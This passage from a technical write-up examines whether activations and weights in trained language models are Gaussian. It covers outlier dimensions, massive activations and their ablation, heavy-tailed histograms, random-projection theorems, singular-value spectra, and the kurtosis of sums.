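The size of the largest activations varies widely between trained language models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models on the same texts. The models' largest recorded activations ranged from 122 to 696,320.

Large activations can make a sum less Gaussian only if they vary across inputs. A coordinate that equals 1,000 on every input shifts the mean of each sum it enters but adds no variance, so the sum is as close to Gaussian as it was before. The best-known large activations vary surprisingly little when we compare the same position in different texts.

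### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The literature describes two kinds of outliers that are easy to confuse. An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is much larger than the others on many tokens. A massive activation is a single very large value that occurs at one coordinate on a few special tokens, often including the first token in the text.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found outlier dimensions in six models of the BERT family, early transformers that learn by filling in missing words, and in four other transformers, including GPT-2. Disabling a few of these dimensions changes less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters but significantly disrupts its performance, although the size of the effect varied among the four non-BERT models. In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel reported values of up to 3,000 in a few coordinates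 of GPT-2's next-to-last layer and found that these coordinates dominated several standard measures of vector similarity.

Interest in outliers grew when engineers tried to run large models with 8-bit integers to save memory. An 8-bit integer has only 127 positive levels. If the scale has to cover a value of 1,264, neighbouring levels are about 10 apart, and a typical value of 0.4 rounds to zero. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by keeping the outlier coordinates in higher precision. It defines an outlier as a coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens.

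Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, then described much larger and much rarer values. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. Their main examples were:

| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Spike tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | First token; first period or line break |
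| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In each of these models, all the massive activations lie in the same two coordinates, whatever the text. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 activations in a layer, and at most four of them are massive. The massive ones appear suddenly at layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces such values to a few early feed-forward blocks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single coordinate of the input to such a block controls whether they appear.

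Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions and massive activations overlap. They applied the criterion from Dettmers and colleagues, required it to hold on more than 90 of 100 texts, and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions had massive activations. The distinction is probably less clean in the older literature. GPT-2 has massive activations on its first token, so the values of 3,000 that Timkey and van Schijndel saw may have been what were later called massive activations.

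Neither criterion requires activations to vary. A coordinate that equals 20 on every token counts as an outlier dimension, and an activation that always equals 1,000 on the first token counts as massive.

### Sizes in current open models

Chen and colleagues used 5,000 samples of prose, code, mathematics and several languages, about 20 million tokens in total. They recorded the residual stream as well as values inside the blocks. In 22 of the 24 models the largest value was in the residual stream. A selection shows the range:

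| Model | Largest activation | Meets the criterion for massive activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | at least 43,008 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | No |

Twenty of the 24 models met the criterion. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-1.5B and three of the four Qwen3.5 models. Qwen2.5-1.5B is borderline because its result depends on which median is used. Sun and colleagues compare a value with the median over all tokens in the layer, while Chen and colleagues compare it with the median of that token's own vector. The ordinary coordinates of this model's spike token are unusually large, with a median of 13.9, so its peak is only about 570 times that median. But 90% of all values in the layer are below about 1.4,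 so the same peak would easily pass if compared with the median of the whole layer.

A model's family predicts its largest activation better than its size does. Larger models within a family usually have larger peaks, but peaks differ far more between families. Peaks also show no steady trend over time. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but fell sharply in Qwen3.5. Two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, had peaks 23 and 14 times lower than ordinary models of similar total size. This is weak evidence about the architecture itself, because there are only two pairs and the models in each may also differ in training.

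Training stage mattered less. The peak of one model, Ling-mini, rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Further training to follow instructions left the peak of Qwen2.5-1.5B unchanged and lowered that of Qwen2.5-32B from 30,848 to 22,144. Because a maximum depends on the texts tested, Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 samples for four models. The results varied by about 10% at most, far less than the differences between families. They did not test texts longer than 4,096 tokens.

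Measurements that leave out the first token can easily miss massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reported maxima of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The Qwen figure agrees with the later measurement. The Llama figure conflicts with Sun and colleagues, who found massive activations in Llama 3 8B, and with *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which found them in two smaller Llama 3.2 models.

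The likely explanation is that Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words whose grammar they were studying. They do not say whether a beginning-of-text marker came before each sentence, which Llama's tokenizer adds by default and Qwen2.5's does not. If they kept the defaults, Llama's spike would have fallen on the marker, which is never one of the studied words, and Qwen's on the first word of the sentence.

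OLMo 2 7B does seem to be a real exception, because Owen and colleagues included the marker and still found no massive activations. Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had massive activations only when the text began with the marker, so whether a model has them can depend on how the input is prepared.

Owen and colleagues also found that some massive activations in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models fell outside the usual locations, on words with ordinary meanings such as "polished" and "cold". In several Gemma models, the values grew from layer to layer instead of staying level.

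### Models with hybrid linear attention

Several recent models are hybrids that use one full-attention layer for every few linear-attention layers. The compute needed for full attention, the ordinary kind, grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less because it compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in models that mix linear and full attention follow the placement of the full-attention layers. They tracked the attention sink, the token that receives the most attention regardless of its meaning. In models where one layer in twelve used full attention, the sink's largest activation peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, across five types of linear attention and two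 model sizes.

Activations fall less between the peaks when the full-attention layers are closer together. In one design with 1.3 billion parameters, activations between two peaks averaged 18% of the height of the lower peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. With full attention in every layer, the peaks merge into the long plateau seen in ordinary transformers.

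The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including the Qwen3.5 family. Qwen3.5 uses a learned gate to scale the output of each full-attention layer. In controlled training runs, Su and colleagues found that such gates greatly reduce the peaks but do not remove them. This fits the low maxima in the Qwen3.5 models, which can fall below a fixed threshold even though the pattern is the same at a smaller scale. Outliers remain important in hybrids, since deleting the four largest coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by a relative 22% to 64% across six trained models.

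### How constant is a massive activation?

Across 100 texts, Sun and colleagues found that massive activations were close to constant relative to their size. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest had a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of its size. In LLaMA2-7B, the mean was 2,556.8 and the standard deviation was 141.0, or 5.5%. The ordinary activations they chose for comparison had standard deviations close to or larger than their means.

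The outliers still vary a great deal in absolute terms. A standard deviation of 14.6 is about 20 times that of an ordinary activation in the same model, and one of 141 is more than 200 times as large.

The rescaling step before each block probably removes most of this variation. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-13B determine nearly the whole length of the first token's vector. RMSNorm divides by a root mean square of about

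$$\sqrt{\frac{1277.5^2 + 787.8^2}{5120}} \approx 21,$$

which turns the two values into roughly −61 and −38 and shrinks a typical value of 0.4 to 0.02. If both massive activations grow by 1%, the divisor also grows by 1% and the result stays the same. They may well move together in this way, because in each model the two have almost identical relative spreads (1.1% and 1.0% in LLaMA2-13B, 5.5% for both in LLaMA2-7B), although Sun and colleagues do not report their correlation.

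The calculation changes if the position in the text can vary too. Take the same coordinate of LLaMA2-13B and draw a token at random from texts of 4,096 tokens. The value is about −1,277.5 with probability 1/4,096 and close to zero otherwise. Ignoring the ordinary variation, its standard deviation is

$$1277.5\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4096}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4096}\right)} \approx 20,$$

and its excess kurtosis is about 4,000. So the same numbers describe a nearly constant quantity at the first position and an extremely heavy-tailed one across positions.

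Li and Subramani measured how strongly this affects the variance by counting how many principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, account for 90% of it in each layer. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-2 and Pythia, one component was enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number was 2,051 out of 4,096.

A single coordinate can dominate the total variance even if only a minority of tokens have large values in it. If one recorded token in ten has a value of 8,000 and the rest have values near zero, the coordinate's variance would be $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}000^2$, or about 5.8 million. The other 1,535 coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a variance of around 1 each, add only about 1,500 in total. The contrast between Qwen and Llama may therefore come largely from which tokens were in the sample.

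A Gaussian model can account for a constant activation if it has a separate mean for each position. This works for LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token is a spike token. It works less well for LLaMA2-7B, where the first period or line break, whose position varies between texts, is also a spike token. If the first period falls at position 12 in 5% of texts, the coordinate at that position is enormous in those texts and ordinary in the rest, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 15 even with the position fixed. Mixtral and other models with many possible spike tokens have the same problem at more positions.

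### Setting massive activations to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues tested whether the remaining variation matters to the model's output by changing the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. In one version they set the values to zero, and in another to their averages over 100 texts. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. A perplexity of 5 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a random choice among five equally likely tokens.

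In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while using the averages left it at 4.88. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations serve as fixed biases that the model needs whatever the input.

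Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models, with the beginning-of-text marker included. They calculated separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, because massive activations differ greatly in size between the two. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
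| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Models differ widely in how much they depend on massive activations. Zeroing them ruined Mistral-7B but made almost no difference in GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-2 or Phi-4. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models depend on them. Replacing the values with their averages, however, was harmless in every model in the table.

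This is good evidence that the variation in massive activations has little effect on ordinary predictions. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because perplexity averages over many tokens and would barely change if the variation mattered on only one input in a million. Low probability estimation is concerned with such inputs. The test also keeps the spike tokens where they are. It shows that the exact size of a massive activation is unimportant once a token has one, but not how much predictions depend on which tokens become spike tokens.

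### Outliers that carry information

Outlier dimensions are less constant. In *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti and colleagues (2022) found that the size of the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa is related to how often a token occurs in the training data. A few words make up a large share of any text while most words are rare, so a coordinate that follows word frequency must vary from token to token. The relation was strongest in the middle layers, where some outlier dimensions had their largest effect on the model's predictions. Others had more effect towards the end, where the relation was weaker.

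Work on newer models supports this. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied outlier dimensions in the last layer, just before a model turns its vector into probabilities for the next token. These dimensions raise the probability of common words. When the researchers kept only the outlier dimensions, the models predicted just a few very common tokens and were occasionally right. Removing a few of the outlier dimensions significantly changed performance.

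The other dimensions can together outweigh this push when the context calls for a rarer word. This makes a Gaussian estimate difficult, because the probability of a rare word depends on how a few large coordinates and many small ones vary together. Treating the outliers as fixed would leave out their part in that variation.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations emerge during training together with adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to keep the same answer when someone makes a small, deliberately harmful change to the input. This happened in small language models, image classifiers and a simple residual network that recognises handwritten digits, so massive activations are not limited to transformers.

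They then set the largest activations to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, the share of unchanged predictions fell from 59% to 2% when they zeroed the top four activations, but only to 57% when they zeroed four at random. In Pythia 160M, it fell from 6.6% to 1.0% when they zeroed the top six, and to 6.1% when they zeroed six at random. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 63% to 26% in the GPT model, so the model got worse in general as well as less robust.

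They explain this geometrically: a ReLU neuron switches on or off where its pre-activation crosses zero, and a very large input coordinate can push the pre-activation so far from zero that small changes to the input cannot switch the neuron. A constant coordinate can do this as well as a varying one. The experiment compares the original values with zero and does not show that their variation carries information about the input, so its results are compatible with massive activations being fixed biases. The effect might help covariance propagation, which is most accurate when pre-activations stay far from zero.

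### Closed models

Measuring activations requires access to a model's internal values, so nearly everything known about outliers comes from models whose weights are public. Chen and colleagues studied only such models and warn that closed ones may behave differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 are open models with very large activations, but this is weak evidence about the companies' closed models, which may use different architectures and training methods. One developer's models can also change greatly in a single generation, as when peak activations fell from 35,328 in Qwen3-32B to the hundreds or low thousands in Qwen3.5. Outside researchers do not know how large the outliers are in the most capable closed models, which tokens carry them, or how much they vary.

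## Leaving the outliers aside, are activations and weights Gaussian?

Activations in trained language models usually have heavier tails than a Gaussian, even without the outliers. Most weight matrices are closer to Gaussian. How Gaussian either looks depends heavily on which values the histogram includes.

### What goes into the histogram

Every value in the residual stream belongs to one coordinate and one token. A histogram can show one coordinate across many tokens, all the coordinates of one token, or all the values pooled. It can also show the projection onto some direction, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates, across many tokens.

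These can give four different answers for the same model. Suppose each token's vector has 1,000 coordinates, each independently positive or negative with equal probability, and that 950 of them have magnitude 1 and 50 have magnitude 4. Then rescale whole vectors so that half the tokens have 0.5 times the average squared length and the other half have 1.5 times.

| Contents of the histogram | Excess kurtosis |
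|---|---|
| One coordinate, across tokens | −1.75 |
| All coordinates of one token | 1.49 |
| All coordinates of all tokens | 2.61 |
| A weighted sum in a random direction, across tokens | about 0.7 |

A single coordinate takes only four values, so its tails are very light. One token's vector mixes small and large coordinates, which makes the tails heavy, and pooling tokens adds variation in vector length. The projection onto the random direction is a sum of 1,000 independent terms, and its excess kurtosis would be within about 0.03 of zero if all the vectors had the same length.

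Covariance propagation depends on the last kind of histogram, but along the neurons' trained directions instead of random ones. Most published histograms are pooled.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In January 2023, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, described the activations of GPT-2 as "nearly Gaussian with outliers". They pooled the values in the residual stream at one block over a sequence of tokens and attributed the bell shape to the central limit theorem.

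Readers disagreed about the shape of the distributions. One found that exponential curves fitted some of the plots better than Gaussians. Another had found in earlier work that activations had tails between exponential and Gaussian, usually closer to exponential, and suggested the logistic distribution. The logistic distribution looks much like a Gaussian, but it has exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 1.2.

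If activations were sums of many small independent contributions, they should be much closer to Gaussian than this. Exponential tails are not heavy enough for the slow convergence of heavy-tailed sums, which a reader pointed out, to be a good explanation. A sum of $n$ equal, independent Laplace terms has an excess kurtosis of $3/n$, which would match the logistic distribution's 1.2 at $n = 2.5$, whereas a feed-forward block in GPT-2 medium sums over 4,096 neurons. Either a few terms dominate these sums, or the terms depend on one another, or the histogram mixes several distributions.

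Conjecture accepted the correction a month later. Its *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) places GPT-2's activations between the logistic and the Gaussian. It also follows Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, through training. The residual stream starts roughly Gaussian and takes on a logistic shape within the first few thousand of about 140,000 steps, so the heavier tails come from training. The largest outliers were too extreme to belong to the same heavy-tailed distribution as the rest, which supports treating them separately.

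A follow-up analysis in 2024 fitted a range of distributions to residual-stream activations from three GPT-2 and three Pythia models. It used machine-written sentences on ten subjects in twelve styles, and pooled activations separately for each combination of layer, subject and style. For Pythia, the logistic distribution and two close relatives fitted best in 85% of cases, and Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, in 7.4%. For GPT-2, the t-distribution fitted best in 37% of cases and the logistic group in about 42%.

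The same analysis found small secondary modes on both sides of the main peak, in a consistent pattern across layers, whereas Conjecture had seen isolated outliers. The modes were clearest for Japanese sentences. Pooling may well explain many of them, because a coordinate whose average is far from zero adds a small bump to a pooled histogram, even if it is Gaussian around that average.

### Larger and newer models

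With one partial exception, measurements on larger models show heavy tails. *DartQuant* (2025) took 1,000 activation samples from each of several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Apart from a few outliers, the values were symmetric around zero with high kurtosis, and the paper models them with a Laplace distribution.

Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, fitted t-distributions to 30 networks. A t-distribution has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, are lower, and Dotzel and colleagues consider a Gaussian to fit equally well when $\nu$ is above about 10. For activations, the average $\nu$ across layers was 5.9 in OPT-1B, 4.5 in BLOOM-7B, 3.0 in LLaMA2-7B and 1.7 in Mistral-7B. A true t-distribution has infinite kurtosis when $\nu$ is 4 or less and infinite variance when it is 2 or less. Activations in a real model have finite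 variance, so the low values are best read as describing the middle of the histogram and its near tails.

The partial exception is *Expected Attention* (2025), a method that predicts which stored tokens a model will need later. It assumes that queries, the vectors used to look up earlier tokens, are roughly Gaussian. The paper reports that queries and the hidden states entering each block look Gaussian apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers, while values inside the blocks look more like a Laplace distribution. Papers may therefore disagree partly because they measured in different places. A query is also a weighted sum over the whole incoming vector, and such sums tend to look Gaussian, as the next subsection explains.

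*RDQ* (2026) applied a standard normality test to each layer of LLaMA-3-8B's residual stream. All but five or six of the 32 layers failed, and one of them had two clear peaks. These failures are hard to interpret on their own, because with enough data even a very nearly Gaussian distribution fails the test.

The Laplace, logistic and t-distributions are all scale mixtures of Gaussians, meaning that each results from drawing a variance at random and then drawing from a Gaussian with that variance. For example, an exponentially distributed variance gives the Laplace distribution. Pooling Gaussian coordinates with unequal variances could therefore produce any of these shapes, so better curve fitting will not settle what causes them.

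*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) avoids the problem by testing all the coordinates together. It compares the best linear prediction of a block's output from its input with the average slope of the output as the input changes. The two are identical when the input is Gaussian, by Stein's lemma. The cosine between them was 0.98 on synthetic inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, but 0.44 on the real inputs (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

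This is strong evidence that the residual stream is not jointly Gaussian, although outliers may contribute to the gap. Differences in vector length probably do not explain all of it, because for a single neuron the two directions would still agree if the inputs were Gaussian apart from a random overall scale. The argument is only approximate for a whole block, which sums many neurons.

### Why a Gaussian projection is weak evidence

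Even a perfectly Gaussian histogram would tell us little about independence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian under two fairly mild conditions. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, gives the theorem for vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with $d$ coordinates each:

- for nearly all vectors, $\lVert x_j\rVert^2/d$ is close to the same number $\sigma^2$, so the lengths are similar;
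- for nearly all pairs, $\langle x_j, x_k\rangle/d$ is close to zero, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

If we choose a direction $\theta$ at random and compute $\langle\theta, x_j\rangle$ for every vector, the histogram of these numbers approaches a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ as $n$ and $d$ grow, even if the coordinates are not independent.

The projection of a single vector $x_j$ onto a random direction is approximately Gaussian with variance $\lVert x_j\rVert^2/d$, which is essentially the result for random weights and a fixed input. If two vectors are nearly perpendicular, their projections onto the same random direction are nearly independent. Projecting many nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length onto one random direction therefore gives something close to many independent draws from the same Gaussian. Under these two conditions, the result for random weights carries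 over to fixed weights and varying inputs.

A random projection can be close to Gaussian even when the terms are strongly dependent, as the earlier example of 1,024 terms built from eleven coin flips shows. The flips have 2,048 possible outcomes, and each outcome gives a vector of 1,024 entries, all $\pm 1$. These vectors have equal lengths, and any two are perpendicular or exact opposites, so both conditions hold. A random weighted sum of the entries is therefore close to Gaussian across the outcomes, even though the plain sum, with every weight equal to 1, is almost always zero.

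Neurons in a trained model are more likely to resemble the plain sum, because their weights are trained to pick out patterns in the data. One reader in the GPT-2 dispute similarly argued that random directions may look fairly Gaussian, but the directions that sparse neurons select are often skewed or have two peaks. Random projections could miss such directions for a long time. Meckes proves that the expected number of random directions needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian one grows exponentially with $d$, although the constants are too loose for the bound to be useful at widths of a few thousand.

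*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) also warns against inferring that data are jointly Gaussian because several projections look normal. It shows that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for most projections to approach one Gaussian.

### When vector lengths vary

If the vectors are nearly perpendicular but their lengths vary, Dümbgen and Zerial show that most projections approach a scale mixture. If $R$ is the distribution of $\lVert x\rVert^2/d$, the limit is

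$$Q = \int \mathcal{N}(0, v)\, R(dv).$$

If half the vectors have $\lVert x\rVert^2/d = 0.5$ and the other half 1.5, a random projection is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with those variances. These variances have mean 1 and variance 0.25, so the mixture's excess kurtosis is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. This accounts for nearly all of the 0.7 in the table at the start of this section.

Random projections can remain non-Gaussian even when the coordinates are independent. In an example from Dümbgen and Zerial, each of $d$ independent coordinates equals $\sqrt{d}$ with probability $\lambda/d$ and zero otherwise. On average, only $\lambda$ coordinates are nonzero, however large $d$ is. The number of nonzero coordinates equals $\lVert x\rVert^2/d$, and its distribution approaches a Poisson distribution as $d$ grows. The excess kurtosis of a random projection approaches $3/\lambda$. With $\lambda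 = 1$, this limit is 3, the same as for a Laplace distribution, and about 37% of the vectors are entirely zero.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) measured how much the lengths of residual-stream vectors vary by grouping vectors that point in similar directions and comparing lengths within each group. Depending on the model's proportions, the 10th percentile was 0.72 to 0.81 times the group's average and the 90th was 1.21 to 1.30 times. If lengths follow a bell curve with that spread, this variation would give random projections an excess kurtosis of between 0.3 and 0.6, up to about half that of a logistic distribution.

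Guda (2026) reports in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that the lengths of residual-stream vectors concentrate in a thin shell, as they would for high-dimensional Gaussian data. But these measurements use only the final token of each prompt, and some of the prompt sets are very uniform, so lengths could easily vary more across all the tokens of ordinary text.

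RMSNorm evens out the vectors' lengths, which largely removes this source of heavy tails before the pre-activations, so the first condition roughly holds there. The second condition is less certain to hold. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction dominates the variance, so most pairs of vectors cannot be nearly perpendicular unless that variance comes from a few tokens. Li and Subramani found that the variance in Llama 3.1 8B is far more spread out, so that model comes much closer to meeting the condition.

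### Histograms of weights

A weight matrix is fixed after training, so a histogram of its entries always pools over rows and columns. Conjecture originally described GPT-2's weights as nearly Gaussian too, without the outliers seen in activations. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that the weights of large models are Gaussian. Its evidence is that, in several models, the average skewness is zero and the average kurtosis is close to the Gaussian value.

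Weight matrices differ in how close they are to Gaussian, which an average across them can hide. In an attention block, the query and key matrices determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves between them. *WaterSIC* (2026) compared each weight matrix in Llama-2-7B with its best-fitting Gaussian and Laplace distributions. For the feed-forward, value and output matrices, the cumulative distribution was never more than one percentage point from the Gaussian. The query and key matrices had heavier tails, and a Laplace distribution fitted the key matrix better in about half the layers.

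Dotzel and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the same model. They fitted t-distributions to its weights, with an average of 6.8 degrees of freedom, and found that the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions was on average 2.5 percentage points smaller than with a Gaussian. This is hard to reconcile with *WaterSIC*, because a fit that is already within one point can't be improved by more than one point. The two results could both hold if the query and key matrices deviate from a Gaussian much more than the others. Dotzel and colleagues also have practical evidence for their fit, since a 4-bit number format designed for a t-distribution gave LLaMA2-7B an average accuracy 0.76% higher than one designed for a Gaussian.

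The best explanation for the heavier tails, from *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (Ding, 2026), is that a matrix's rows and columns differ in scale. Ding rescales the rows and columns in turn until each has a root mean square of 1, then examines the distribution of the rescaled values. In small models that Ding trained, these values matched a Gaussian to within 0.26% at every quantile shown, up to the 99th percentile. The spread of scales across rows or columns also predicted how far the original pooled histogram departed from a Gaussian. In the public Pythia models, the query and key matrices differed most from the other matrices before rescaling and looked much like them afterwards.

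The heavier tails of query and key weights come largely from pooling rows whose weights differ in scale, which produces another scale mixture. Ding also started models from Laplace and uniform weights, and their cores moved to the same Gaussian shape within 10,000 steps, so the Gaussian core is not simply left over from initialisation. The shape of the far tails is still an open question, and in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix about 168,000 weights lie beyond the 99th percentile.

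### Power-law singular values

A weight matrix can have a nearly Gaussian histogram without being random, because a histogram doesn't show where each entry is in the matrix. The singular values reflect some of that arrangement. They measure how much the matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

For a large matrix with independent entries of variance $\sigma^2$, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values. If the matrix has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, they lie almost entirely between

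$$\sigma\,\big|\sqrt{N}-\sqrt{M}\big| \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\,\big(\sqrt{N}+\sqrt{M}\big).$$

For a feed-forward matrix of 16,384 by 4,096, the singular values range from $64\sigma$ to $192\sigma$, so the largest is only three times the smallest.

Trained weight matrices have a few singular values much larger than the rest. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built a theory of "heavy-tailed self-regularization" on this observation, beginning with *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They fit the upper tail of the squared singular values $\lambda$ with a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports such tails in nearly all large pretrained networks and finds that smaller exponents go with better performance on new data. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues study why in *Why Heavy-Tailed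 Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). They derive a score from the final layer's singular values alone and find that it tracks accuracy in image networks, Pythia and Qwen3.5.

A matrix can have power-law singular values even if its entries look Gaussian. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix would leave their histogram unchanged, but the singular values would fall back close to the Marchenko–Pastur range. Wilson and colleagues use a family of random matrices whose singular values are heavy-tailed even when the entries are not.

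A popular explanation is that the power law in the weights comes from the data, since the covariance of language data has one too. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) points out that if the data were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data should have the same exponents.

It is doubtful that the tails are really power laws. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, examined image-recognition networks with the Hill estimator, which measures the exponent locally along the tail. For a true power law, the estimate would be flat over some stretch of the tail, but for most of the networks it was not. Formal tests rejected a power law in six of eight cases. Thamm and colleagues agree that the tails are heavy, but treat the fitted exponent as a heuristic for comparing spectra. They also found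 that most singular values behaved like those of a random matrix, with the learned information concentrated in the largest few.

The evidence for transformers is similarly mixed. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) notes that a power law and a log-normal distribution are almost impossible to tell apart without a very large dataset. It adopts the power law as a reasonable choice, and finds that this distribution fits only some matrices significantly better than an exponential does.

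### What the singular values imply about activations

A heavy-tailed spectrum in a weight matrix does not by itself make activations heavy-tailed. If the input to the matrix is jointly Gaussian, so is the output, whatever the singular values. A few large singular values make some output directions vary much more than others and make neurons more correlated, but covariance propagation accounts for both effects exactly.

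Singular values matter more for the similarity scores in attention, which are products of two vectors instead of weighted sums of one. A score has the form $\sum_k s_k a_k b_k$, where $s_k$ is a singular value of the combined query and key matrices and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are coordinates of the two tokens. If all the $a_k$ and $b_k$ were independent standard Gaussians, the excess kurtosis of the score would be $6/r$, with

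$$r = \frac{\big(\sum_k s_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4}.$$

In this case $r$ is the effective number of terms. With 128 equal singular values, the excess kurtosis is about 0.05. If a few large values reduce $r$ to 6, the excess kurtosis rises to 1.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, measured $r$ in 39 layers selected from four models for their heavy-tailed spectra, and found median values between 5.5 and 7.4. They also proved a lower bound on the kurtosis of the scores that allows for real, dependent inputs. Because the bound depends on $r$ and not on the fitted power-law exponent alone, the tail does not have to be a true power law.

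The bound guarantees only a small excess kurtosis, with medians of 0.09 to 0.21, but Shihab and colleagues report much larger values in the scores themselves. The bound also requires that the products $a_k b_k$ have positive fourth cumulants on balance and that the dependence between them not cancel the effect. The data supported a positive bound in 28 of the 39 layers. In the other 11, a concentrated spectrum was not enough to establish that the scores were heavy-tailed.

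## Which condition of the central limit theorem fails?

Trained language models violate two of the theorem's assumptions. The terms of a pre-activation depend on one another, and a few of them can occasionally be so large that they remain significant in a sum of thousands of terms. The theorem also requires finite variance, which always holds in a real network.

The theorem describes a limit as the number of terms grows, but a network has a fixed width. In practice, we need to know how far a sum of a few thousand terms remains from Gaussian, which excess kurtosis measures.

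### The kurtosis of a sum

The formula for the excess kurtosis of a sum, given in the first section without proof, takes only a few lines to derive. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent, with mean zero and variances $a$ and $b$. In the expansion of $(X+Y)^4$, every term with an odd power averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(X+Y)^4] = \mathbb{E}[X^4] + 6ab + \mathbb{E}[Y^4].$$

The fourth cumulant is the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance. For $X+Y$, the subtracted term is $3(a+b)^2 = 3a^2 + 6ab + 3b^2$. The two $6ab$ terms cancel, so the fourth cumulant of the sum is the fourth cumulant of $X$ plus that of $Y$. Adding independent terms one at a time gives the same result for any number of them.

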